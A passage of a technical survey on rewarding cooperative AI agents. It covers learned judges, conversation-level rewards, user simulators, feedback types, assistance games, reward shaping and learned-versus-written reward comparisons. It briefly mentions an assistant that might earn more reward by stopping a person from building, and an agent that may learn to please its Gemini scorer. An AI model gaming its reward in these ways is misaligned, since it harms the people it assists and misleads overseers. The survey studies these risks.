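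The same project used learned judgement where checks were unavailable. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on, a Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted its scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. At first, the agent reached the success threshold of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it reached the threshold on all of them.

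Gemini supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini scores highly. In a more independent test, a person guided an agent trained this way through the game. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original agent. This is progress in the game itself, although it comes from a single demonstration.

### Rewards for whole conversations

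Recent work on language assistants makes a related argument about time. A user often begins with a vague request and works out the details during the conversation. If training rewards each response on its own, an immediate answer tends to score better than a question, even when the question would lead to a better result.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a response for the conversation that follows from it. Their method has four steps:

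1. The assistant produces a response to the conversation so far.
2. A language model plays the user, with a goal that the assistant doesn't know, and the two continue for a few turns.
3. The system scores the resulting conversation.
4. The average score over several possible continuations becomes the reward for the original response.

The score is a measure of task success plus a language model's rating of the interaction, from 0 to 1, minus a penalty of up to 1 for length. Suppose an assistant guesses what the user wants and the final program fails. A task score of 0, an interaction rating of 0.5 and a length penalty of 0.4 give a total of 0.1. If the assistant asks a question first and the final program works, a task score of 1, a rating of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.3 give 1.5. The assistant is rewarded for asking the question even though the question doesn't solve any of the task by itself.

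In a real example from the study, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The first response supplied code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The second began by asking about the user's preferences. A language model that rated only immediate helpfulness scored the first response higher. The forward-looking reward was higher for the second, which led to a program that passed every test.

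*CollabLLM* is only partly a case of learned reward. Wu and colleagues collected no human labels for training. A written metric measures task success, such as the share of tests passed or the similarity to a reference document, and human judgement enters only through what the judging model had already learned. On the document task, the same reward terms worked less well when the researchers applied them to the immediate response. The source of the reward was the same in both cases, so the gain there came from looking ahead.

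The best-known result from simulated tests is an average improvement in task performance of 18.5% over the best baseline, but this figure is relative. In the coding task, the pass rate rose from 11.0% for a model instructed to ask questions to 13.0% for one of the trained versions. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The evidence from human users is more relevant to cooperation. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write documents with an assistant. Those who worked with the trained assistant reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who worked with the original model. The trained assistant could also ask too much, and one participant complained of having to repeat information. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

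### Who plays the user?

The reward in such training depends on a simulated user, which may not behave like real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulated user, keeping the initial assistant, training algorithm, judging models and scoring instructions the same. The judges knew the user's goal, while the assistant had to infer it from the conversation.

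One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person, and the other was the same model after further training on what real users wrote to ChatGPT. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

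The first assistant had earned more reward from its simulated partner during training, but the improvement didn't carry over to people. As in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen experiment, the choice of training partner affected cooperation with people even though the reward rule stayed the same.

In an automated test, the assistant trained with the realistic user satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with the role-playing model, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics and coding depends mainly on finding the correct answer, whereas creative work depends on accommodating the user. This fits the case for learning from people where success is hard to specify.

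This result is hard to reconcile with the gains from *CollabLLM*, which also used a role-playing user, though the two studies differ in their tasks, assistants and rewards. *CollabLLM* scored conversations partly against reference solutions, which may have made its training less dependent on a realistic user, but neither study tests this explanation.

A newer approach takes the reward directly from the simulated user. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to privately assess the assistant before each reply. Each assessment includes a short thought, a reaction and a rating from 1 to 5. The rating is meant to capture dissatisfaction that real users may not voice, such as when they rephrase a request without complaining that the last answer was poor. Training on these ratings used less than half the compute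 of training with separate judging models and produced assistants that performed as well.

The approach learned how people write from people, but much of what it learned about their satisfaction came from training labels produced by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read real conversations and inferred what the users thought of each response. Gemini classed about 85% of reactions as neutral, 14% as criticism and 1% as praise. On conversations withheld from training, the largest simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with Gemini's labels.

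### Learning from several kinds of feedback

People can express judgements in many ways. In Playhouse, they marked moments and sometimes took control from the agent. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define six kinds of feedback, which would look like this in the kitchen:

| Feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Rating | "This clip deserves 7 out of 10." |
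| Comparison | "The first clip is better than the second." |
| Demonstration | The person shows how to make and serve a soup. |
| Correction | The person replays a poor clip with a better route to the pot. |
| Description | "Holding an onion beside a full pot is worth little." |
| Comparison of descriptions | "Waiting with a dish is better than waiting with an onion." |

The researchers fitted a separate reward model to each kind of feedback and trained agents in ten environments, none of them cooperative. They generated all the feedback from an oracle reward. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched experts trained on the oracle reward. In others, including the simulated walking and swimming tasks Ant and Swimmer, the agents did much worse, even though the feedback contained no errors.

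Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, but the simulation may overstate how well descriptions in particular would work with real people. Each simulated description gave the average oracle reward for a group of similar situations, and few people could estimate the reward for a kitchen situation that accurately.

Combining different kinds of feedback raises the problem of how much each should count. A demonstration and a comparison have no common unit, so designers often choose weights by hand. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, avoid this by treating every piece of feedback as evidence about one hidden reward function R. By Bayes' rule,

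P(R | all feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R).

Each factor is the probability that people would give that feedback if R were their true reward. For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula gives this probability. For stops, where a person interrupts the agent, the probability rises as the agent's mistakes accumulate.

Suppose there are only two candidate rewards for a kitchen helper, and both are equally likely at first. One counts only soups, while the other also penalises blocking the partner. A person prefers a clip with faster deliveries, a choice that has a probability of 0.73 under the first reward and 0.60 under the second. The person later stops the helper when it blocks the way, which has a probability of 0.05 under the first reward and 0.30 under the second. Multiplying the two probabilities for each reward gives 0.0365 and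 0.18, so the reward that penalises blocking now has a probability of 83%. The stop outweighs the comparison because it would be much less likely if only soups mattered. Realistic tasks have far too many candidate rewards to list, so Baur and colleagues train neural networks to approximate the result.

They tested the method on six tasks with one agent each, using simulated feedback. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100. Agents trained on all four kinds of feedback together scored between 93.5 and 100. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, agents trained on demonstrations alone did better, scoring 115.7 compared with 93.5 for the combination.

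The agents trained on combined kinds of feedback in these tests also benefited from more feedback in total. When the researchers fixed the total amount, combinations matched or beat the best single kind in tasks with continuous states, such as Lunar Lander, but using only one informative kind was often better in the small grid worlds.

Combining several kinds of feedback helped more clearly when some of it was unreliable. In two grid worlds, the researchers made one kind of feedback worse than the model assumed. With faulty comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance, while methods that used a single kind of feedback sometimes kept only 10%. With faulty demonstrations, the combined method kept only 38% to 50%.

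That weakness matters for cooperation because the model assumes that demonstrators mostly choose the best action for the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of paperclips and staples shows why a cooperative person might deliberately choose a different action to teach. Assistance games account for this possibility explicitly.

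## The case for using both

Researchers who want to use both kinds of reward accept the criticisms of each. A written reward leaves things out, and a reward model can be wrong about behaviour that nobody judged, so agents should not treat either as final. Some methods treat every reward as evidence about a goal that the agent doesn't know. Others keep the written reward and add a learned one to it.

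### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. She considers only maps with dirt and grass, and the reward works on those. Then the robot meets lava, which her reward doesn't mention, and drives straight through it. The robot failed because it applied her reward literally to a map she hadn't considered.

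Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is the true return that an agent following the written reward would earn in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

Suppose a designer writes "20 points per soup" for a kitchen so roomy that the cooks never get in each other's way, whatever reward they follow. The true reward might count only soups, or it might also penalise blocking. Both possibilities explain the designer's choice equally well, because blocking never happens in that kitchen. A helper that considers both will be unsure whether blocking matters when it moves to a narrow kitchen, while one that takes the 20 points literally will act as if it doesn't.

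The robot still needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it choose the route with the best worst case across the candidate rewards. If three equally likely candidates value a square of lava at +2, 0 and −2, the robot counts each lava square as −2. Maximising the average instead wouldn't help, because the average is just another reward function. In this example it values lava at 0, so the robot would drive through. In simple simulated maps, the robot that planned for the worst case reliably avoided the lava.

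A harder version of the experiment used a learned reward, which is closer to a modern reward model. The robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square and no label for lava. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, so the reward's output for lava was arbitrary. Treating this learned reward as evidence of what the designer wanted kept the robot out of the lava about as well as before. Results were much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort every square into one of the three known types, because the classifier could label lava as the target. The approach can therefore extend to learned rewards, but it works best when the agent's inputs still show that something is new.

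Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this kind of caution would make their robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They expected that asking the designer further questions would be a better use of the robot's uncertainty. Their experiments involved no human designers. The method can find the true reward only if the list of candidates includes something close to it.

### When it pays to ask

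Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined a cooperative game in 2016 that later researchers call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the agent has a reason to ask. Both players know in advance how probable each goal is, and they see each other's actions. Teaching and learning need no separate rewards because both raise the shared return. The agent needs to track only the current state and the probability it assigns to each goal.

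Suppose an agent gives one goal a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Acting on the more likely goal earns a reward of 10 if the guess is right and −10 if it is wrong, so the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking the person reveals the goal but reduces the reward by 1, so the expected reward is 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that treats its best guess as certain expects 10 from acting at once, so it never asks. An agent that tracks its uncertainty asks whenever it is less than 95% sure, because 95% is the point where acting immediately also has an expected reward of 9.

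The agent in this example maximises expected reward, without the extra caution of the robot in the lava world. Uncertainty affects its choice because it can still learn more before committing.

### Building a house without the blueprint

Earlier researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point whenever either does so incorrectly.

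The assistant therefore trains on an environment reward from a program that has access to the blueprint. It learns to infer the blueprint from the person's actions, and it has no access to the program's scores after training.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then rewarded it only for the blocks it placed, which helped slightly. They warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

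AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network has four outputs:

1. a probability for each action the assistant could take;
2. an estimate of the reward still to come;
3. a probability for each type of block at every location in the finished house;
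4. a prediction of the person's next action.

The search uses the last two outputs to simulate what would follow from each action and how much reward it would bring, averaged over the houses the person might want. The table shows results with a simulated person and houses that the assistant hadn't seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
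|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play.

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with an assistant that had learned by imitation. They rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. After a person removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them, and participants were impressed by how it responded to these corrections.

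Laidlaw and colleagues did not include an assistant trained on a reward model. They argue that judges would struggle to say whether, for instance, moving left was more helpful than moving up. Abramson and colleagues' raters avoided this difficulty in Playhouse by marking progress over longer stretches, so the comparison looks feasible. Without it, the results show that an assistance game can produce a useful partner in a fairly complex task, but not that it produces a better one than a learned reward would.

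### Choosing what to observe

An assistant can also influence how much a person's behaviour reveals. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) give the example of a learner that unlocks doors in a maze for a person heading for a target. The learner doesn't know where the target is. At the start of each episode, it commits to a policy, which amounts to choosing a maze layout, and the person responds.

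Suppose the target is in either the north room or the south room, and the only open route to either is through one hall. The learner can't tell which room the person wants by watching them cross the hall. If the learner also opens a shortcut that leads only to the north room, the person will take it if the target is there and ignore it otherwise.

The learner keeps only those reward functions that make the person's response optimal in every layout so far. A new layout can therefore rule out rewards that more demonstrations in the same maze might not. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that the learner can learn the reward efficiently when its policies strongly affect what happens in the environment. In their experiments with mazes and randomly generated problems, it estimated the reward much better than standard inverse reinforcement learning. The theory assumes that the person knows the learner's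 whole policy before moving, which is a lot to expect of a human partner.

### The costs of modelling a person

The computation needed to solve an assistance game exactly grows quickly with the number of goals the person might have. The original method has to evaluate every rule that assigns an action to each possible goal. In a game where each player can add one of three ingredients or nothing, two possible recipes give 4² = 16 such rules. With the robot's four actions, that makes 64 options at every step. Ten recipes give about 4.2 million options.

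*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduces the number to four, however many recipes there are, by calculating the person's best reply to each of the robot's plans. This made exact methods several orders of magnitude faster, but they still can't handle anywhere near 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. AssistanceZero can handle that many because it solves the problem approximately.

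The need for a model of human behaviour is harder to avoid. In the earlier example, asking was worth 9 because the answer was always right. If the person sometimes misunderstands the question and gives the right answer only 60% of the time, an agent that follows the answer can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 1, which is less than the 2 it could expect from acting at once. An agent that wrongly believes the answers are always right will still keep asking.

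Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of the human builder. One, trained with PPO to maximise reward, finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The two purely reward-seeking models produced the worst assistants. Models that only imitated people were too slow, and the most accurate finished 41% in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. The best assistants came from models that looked for rewarding actions but favoured those a person would probably take. The model they chose from this group for the human study finished 75% in ten minutes. It had learned to imitate people from just 18 recorded sessions with five participants.

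An assistance game needs a model of how people act, while a reward model needs judgements of what they like. Either can fail on behaviour that its data don't cover. Suh and colleagues saw such a failure when an assistant's gains with a simulated user disappeared with real users. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant did help real people, but the task had a precise blueprint and a narrow range of useful actions.

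The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) raises the concern that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it optimally, because a good teacher also has to consider how the robot learns.

Someone also has to supply the set of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used houses that people had built in an earlier study. An assistant trained on those houses would be unlikely to infer that someone wanted a bridge.

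### Adding a learned reward without changing the goal

The simplest way to use both rewards is to add them together. If the learned part takes the form of potential-based shaping, the best policy stays the same, and the potential Φ can come from a trained model as easily as from a designer. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0),

because all the potentials in between cancel out. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s_0) is left, and the agents can't influence that.

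Suppose there is no discounting, and a model assigns a value of 2 to the starting kitchen, 5 to a full pot and 8 to a plated soup. A pair of cooks who pass through these stages before the episode ends receive extra rewards of 3, 3 and −8, for a total of −2. A pair who stand still receive 0, 0 and −2, for the same total. The extra rewards encourage the first pair along the way without favouring either pair overall.

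Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) prove in *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions have the same best policies if their returns differ by the same constant in every possible episode. Potential-based shaping meets this condition when every episode starts in the same state and ends with a potential of zero.

The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged holds even when the written reward is wrong. If that reward counts only soups, and the best policy under it involves pushing past a partner, adding a shaping term from a model that penalizes pushing will not change which policy is best. A designer who wants the learned reward to correct the goal has to add a term that can change the best policy, and then needs another safeguard in case that term is bad.

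### Turning comments into reward terms

*M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets people add reward terms by watching recordings of the agents and commenting in ordinary language. Three cooks have to prepare a salad together in a version of Overcooked where each sees only a 5 × 5 area. The environment gives 200 points for delivering the correct salad and −50 for delivering anything else. Training pauses at most five times for a person to comment.

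One comment was that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion. A language model identifies which chef each comment concerns and chooses a reward template, such as one for being near an object, performing an action or reaching a certain state. For this comment, it chose the negative of the distance between the red chef and the onion. The model only selects and fills in templates, whereas the language models that Urgun and Gungor used wrote whole reward programs.

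This distance term applies at every step and doesn't cancel out, so it isn't potential-based shaping. Suppose it has the same weight as the salad reward and an episode lasts 100 steps. A red chef who stays one tile from the onion loses 100 points. A chef who averages four tiles away while helping to deliver a salad loses 400 and gains 200, ending on −200. The best policy would be to stay near the onion.

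Wang and colleagues guard against this by adjusting the weight of each reward term. Each new term joins a pool that includes the original reward, and older terms gradually lose weight. After another round of training, the system measures the agents' performance on the original reward. If it has improved, the newest term gains weight. Otherwise, that term loses weight.

The environment reward is therefore part of the total reward and also the measure of whether a comment helped. This gives some protection against bad advice. When the researchers supplied the comment that there was nothing to improve, the cooks did only slightly worse than a baseline trained without feedback. But the same rule would reduce the weight of good advice about anything the salad reward leaves out. If someone told a cook to stop crowding its partner and deliveries fell as a result, the system would count the comment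 as unhelpful.

M3HF did better than the other training methods in all three kitchens and with both recipes. In a kitchen that divides the cooks, it reached an average return of 102.7 on the harder recipe, compared with 43.1 when feedback was given only once, at the start. Feedback on the agents' current mistakes therefore seems to matter a great deal.

The study also compares M3HF with a simple written bonus for picking up or chopping ingredients. The bonus reached a return of 94.9 after 1,000 training iterations, while M3HF reached 164.8 after 400. The recipe and kitchen were the same as in the test that gave M3HF 102.7, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Human comments have a large advantage over the written bonus if the higher figure is right, but only a small final advantage if the lower one is. Each result is based on three training runs.

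### Preferences from the final score

A reward model can also be trained on labels from the environment. Bui and colleagues consider teams that receive a reward only at the end of an episode, so it is hard to tell which of hundreds of joint actions mattered. Their system compares pairs of episodes and labels the one with the higher final reward as better. It then learns rewards for individual steps that would explain these preferences, and trains the team on those rewards. The process repeats as the team improves.

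This version uses no human opinions, so preference learning only spreads a written reward over the steps of an episode. In a second version, a small language model reads summaries of two episodes and chooses the better episode. The summaries include the final result and details such as unit health, so the model can choose a well-coordinated victory over a lucky one.

The researchers tested both versions in nine combat scenarios from SMACv2, a set of cooperative tasks based on the strategy game StarCraft II. These are the win rates in three of them:

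| Training signal | Protoss, 5 against 5 | Terran, 5 against 5 | Terran, 10 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 0.0% | 32.0% | 23.1% |
| Step rewards fitted directly to the final reward | 27.0% | 38.1% | 28.2% |
| Preferences from the final reward | 44.0% | 46.8% | 38.2% |
| Preferences from the language model | 48.3% | 55.5% | 38.1% |

Most of the gain came from the final reward, after the system had turned it into preferences. The language model added about three percentage points on average across the nine scenarios. No team in the comparison trained on a dense written reward, so the results don't show whether learning the step rewards works better than writing them.

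Bui and colleagues also prove that the learned reward eventually matches the true one, apart from a constant in each episode's return. The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and cover every possible pair of episodes many times. Labels from the final reward don't meet the first condition because the episode with the higher score is always preferred, so the labels show which score is higher but not by how much.

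When outcomes depend on chance, a learned reward can rank every pair of episodes correctly and still give the worse policy a higher average. Suppose one joint policy always scores 6, while another scores 10 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 5. If the learned reward assigns 0, 2 and 10 to scores of 0, 6 and 10, it ranks the episodes correctly, but the first policy's average reward is 2 and the second's is 5.

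### When each agent's reward works against the group

So far, the agents have shared a reward. In a social dilemma, each agent has its own, and the group ends up worse off when every agent pursues only its own. With overfishing, for example, a reward for each fish caught correctly describes what every fisher wants, but fishers who pursue it too eagerly will empty the sea. The case for combining rewards here is that an individual reward encourages agents to catch fish, while a shared one encourages them to preserve the stock.

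In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) studied two agents that pick apples from a shared tree. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain. The researchers recorded 500 episodes of random behaviour, removing some of the apples halfway through each one, and scored how well the group coped.

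The score combines four measures: how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how equally the agents shared the food, and how long the agents went without food. It compares each measure with its level in an undisturbed episode and takes the harmonic mean, which gives low values a lot of influence. If three measures stay at their normal level of 1 and the fourth falls to 0.25, the harmonic mean is 0.57, while an ordinary average would be 0.81. A group therefore can't make up for starving one agent by feeding the other very well.

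These scores determined which episodes the reward model should prefer, so the labels came from an oracle reward rather than from people. The researchers then compared agents trained only on the learned reward with agents that also received their usual reward for eating. Several learned rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula produced agents that preserved the apples and scored well on resilience, but they did so by eating very little.

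The researchers chose the version that did best on a combination of resilience, total reward, consistency and not eating the last apple. It added the individual reward for eating to a learned group reward. The group reward was a weighted sum of six hand-designed quantities, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one, and only the weights were learned from the preferences. Neural networks that worked directly from the state did less well, probably because 500 episodes were too few.

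The final test introduced three disruptions over 5,000 steps. Apples disappeared at step 1,250, regrowth slowed from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random between steps 3,750 and 3,900. Agents trained with the combined reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, far less often than the baseline agents did. They also ate more apples in total, and the apples lasted longer. Their resilience score was significantly higher than that of agents trained with PPO on apples alone, but not significantly higher than that of agents trained with QMIX, an algorithm designed for teams.

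The researchers repeated the process in a larger world with four agents and three trees, this time removing apples once, at step 300 of 2,000:

| Reward | Resilience score | Apples eaten | Episode length | Last apple eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples plus learned group reward | 0.889 | 22.9 | 1,923 steps | 6 of 50 episodes |
| Apples only | 0.814 | 16.7 | 1,450 steps | 25 of 50 episodes |
| Random behaviour | 0.274 | 14.5 | 760 steps | 50 of 50 episodes |

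The difference in resilience between the first two rows isn't statistically significant, even though the reward model learned from resilience. But the agents with the combined reward ate significantly more and lasted significantly longer. In the smaller world, avoiding the last apple was one of the criteria for choosing the reward, so success on that measure is less surprising than it looks.

All the trained baselines earned points only for eating apples. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues didn't test agents with a hand-written group reward, such as a penalty for taking the last apple. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a group reward helps when individual rewards conflict with the common interest, but it doesn't show that the group reward had to be learned.

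## Do teams trained on learned rewards perform as well?

Few studies have compared written and learned rewards using the same kind of team on the same tasks. Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training pairs of small language models both ways on four tasks. The learned reward improved the teams on all four, but on most tasks the gain was much smaller than with the written reward, which had been used to produce the learned reward's labels.

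### From joint answers to a trained team

Three of the tasks also appear in the case for written rewards: summarising a Reddit post, writing a Python program in two parts, and dividing up calls to external functions. In the fourth, two agents plan a trip of up to five days. One arranges the route, transport and accommodation, and the other chooses restaurants and attractions. Neither sees the other's choices, and a program merges them into one itinerary. A plan passes if it makes basic sense, for instance by scheduling each activity in the city where the travellers are that day. It fully succeeds only if it also stays within the budget and meets requests such as a type of room.

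Training with the learned reward proceeds in rounds:

1. The team produces a joint answer to a task, and a comparator, by default a copy of the current team, produces another.
2. The oracle reward scores both answers. The higher score wins the preference label, and the system discards ties.
3. From 20 labelled pairs, the system keeps the four whose winning answers have the highest oracle reward. It adds them to pairs from earlier rounds, which count for less.
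4. The system fits the reward model to these pairs and keeps it fixed until the next round.
5. The team makes four attempts at each training task, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm makes attempts that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose the reward model gives the four attempts 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1, so the best attempt is 1 above it. Because that average includes the attempt itself, the algorithm multiplies the difference by 4/3. This gives 1.33, which is the best attempt's lead over the average of the other three. Both agents get this same credit. A penalty discourages them from drifting far from their starting models.

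The teams trained on the oracle reward use the same group-relative algorithm, with the oracle's scores in place of the model's predictions. This makes the comparison unusually clean, except that in step 3 the oracle reward is used to select the best pairs as well as to label them. A person who only says which of two answers is better provides no score for selecting pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest selecting them with a learned reward model or a hand-written metric instead, but their main results depend on the oracle.

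They also tested a direct method that needs no reward model. It treats a change in the team's own behaviour as an implied reward:

implied reward = 0.1 × log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start).

When two agents work separately, the probability of a joint answer is the product of the probabilities of their individual answers. Suppose the team has become twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one. The implied rewards are about 0.07 and −0.07, and from their difference the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 53% chance that the judge favors the preferred answer. Because the judge did favor it, training raises this figure by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

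### How much of the improvement survives

The table compares teams whose agents work separately. Each trained result is an average over five runs.

| Measure | Untrained team | Oracle reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary score | 22.9 | 93.5 | 86.3 |
| Code pass rate | 50.0% | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Correct tool calls | 12.8% | 43.8% | 22.7% |
| Travel pass rate | 66.2% | 76.2% | 70.5% |
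| Programs that use the helper function | 18.4% | 37.9% | 40.2% |
| Travel plans that fully succeed | 8.3% | 12.5% | 13.1% |

On summarisation, the learned reward produced 90% as much improvement as the oracle reward. The share was 52% for code, 43% for the travel pass rate and 32% for tool calls.

Some of these gaps are uncertain because the tests are small and the results table gives no margins of error. The coding test has 16 problems, so a 10.3-point gap is fewer than two problems. The travel test has 22 trips, so the 5.7-point gap in the pass rate is little more than one trip. The tool-use gap is better supported because it amounts to about eight of 40 requests.

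The same arithmetic applies to the last two rows, where the learned reward did better. Its lead in full travel success equals about an eighth of a trip per run. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents learned finer distinctions because the preference data contained many answers of similar quality, such as correct programs that divided the work differently. That may be true, but the differences are too small to need an explanation.

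### Which results "approach" the oracle reward

Liu and colleagues say their method approaches the performance of training on well-defined rewards, with differences of less than 1% in summary score and travel pass rate. Those figures come from the best configuration for each task. The direct method with separate agents scored 92.9 on summaries, and a reward model with a central coordinator reached a 76.4% pass rate on travel.

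Comparing the coordinator (76.4%) with two separate agents trained on the oracle reward (76.2%) doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the coordinator is a single model about as large as the two agents combined and sees everything that both of them see. The mismatch is even clearer in tool use. A coordinator trained with the direct method got 48.3% of requests right, compared with 43.8% for the oracle-trained team, but a single model of similar size got 47.5% right before any training.

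The best configuration also varies by task. The direct method nearly matched the oracle reward on summaries, but with separate agents on the travel task it lowered the pass rate to 41.5%, far below the untrained team's, and none of its plans fully succeeded. Researchers with an oracle reward can detect this failure and switch methods, but a developer who uses preferences because no oracle reward exists would need another way to detect it.

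The paper's results for a single larger model suggest that teamwork accounts for part of the learned reward's disadvantage. The learned reward gave higher pass rates than the oracle reward on code (65.0% against 61.8%) and travel (75.6% against 74.5%). Tool use was nearly level, although neither reward improved it much. The learned reward still did worse on summaries (79.4 against 91.7) and much worse on full travel success (5.6% against 25.0%).

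Earlier work outside the team setting also found that preferences can be enough. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Munos, Piot and colleagues (2024) trained on preferences in a multi-turn task that had an explicit reward, and matched the performance of an algorithm that used the reward directly. A team has many more possible joint behaviours for the labels to cover, which would explain a larger drop in performance, but Liu and colleagues' single-model and team experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation.

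### Why a critic helped one reward and ruined the other

The group-relative algorithm compares an attempt with other attempts at the same task. Many algorithms instead use a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. If an attempt earns more reward than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes it more probable. A centralised critic sees the observations and actions of all the agents during training, even though each agent later acts on only its own observations.

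With the oracle reward, switching to a centralised critic improved every measure of quality. With the learned reward, the same switch was disastrous:

| Measure | Oracle, group average | Oracle, critic | Learned, group average | Learned, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary score | 93.5 | 95.2 | 86.3 | 23.9 |
| Code pass rate | 71.3% | 75.2% | 61.0% | 46.5% |
| Correct tool calls | 43.8% | 53.4% | 22.7% | 7.2% |
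| Travel pass rate | 76.2% | 84.3% | 70.5% | 37.5% |

Except on summaries, the teams in the last column did worse than they had before training. On summaries, they gained a single point.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the critic having to learn from a reward model that is inaccurate, especially early on, and that changes between rounds. The critic's errors then add to the model's. The critic can mislead training even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Comparisons don't determine a reward's zero point, so refitting the model might raise all its outputs by 3. The group's average also rises by 3, so each attempt's score relative to that average stays the same. But a critic trained on the old outputs now predicts values that are 3 too low, so for a while even poor answers seem better than expected, and the algorithm reinforces them. The experiments don't show how much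 of the damage came from shifts like this and how much from errors in the reward model.

The result also widens the practical gap between the two rewards, because a developer with a reliable written reward can use the stronger algorithm. If each reward is paired with whichever of these two algorithms suits it better, the difference in correct tool calls grows from 21.1 to 30.7 points, and the difference in travel pass rate grows from 5.7 to 13.8 points.

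### Fresh labels and suitable opponents

Collecting labels during training made a large difference. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues collected all 80 preference pairs before training and kept the best 16. In another, they collected 20 pairs in each of four rounds and kept the best four each time. Their default method also collects pairs in rounds, but gives older pairs less weight.

| Labels for the reward model | Summary score | Code pass rate | Correct tool calls | Travel pass rate |
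|---|---|---|---|---|
| All before training | 70.9 | 46.4% | 7.5% | 63.6% |
| In rounds, equal number | 76.0 | 59.7% | 14.8% | 69.8% |
| In rounds, older pairs count less | 86.3 | 61.0% | 22.7% | 70.5% |

Teams trained using labels collected before training did worse than untrained teams on every task except summarization. More labels of this kind may not help. On the coding task, training got stuck with one agent writing the whole program while the other stayed idle, no matter how many pairs the researchers added. The original models rarely cooperated, so the early data contained almost no examples of good cooperation for the oracle to prefer.

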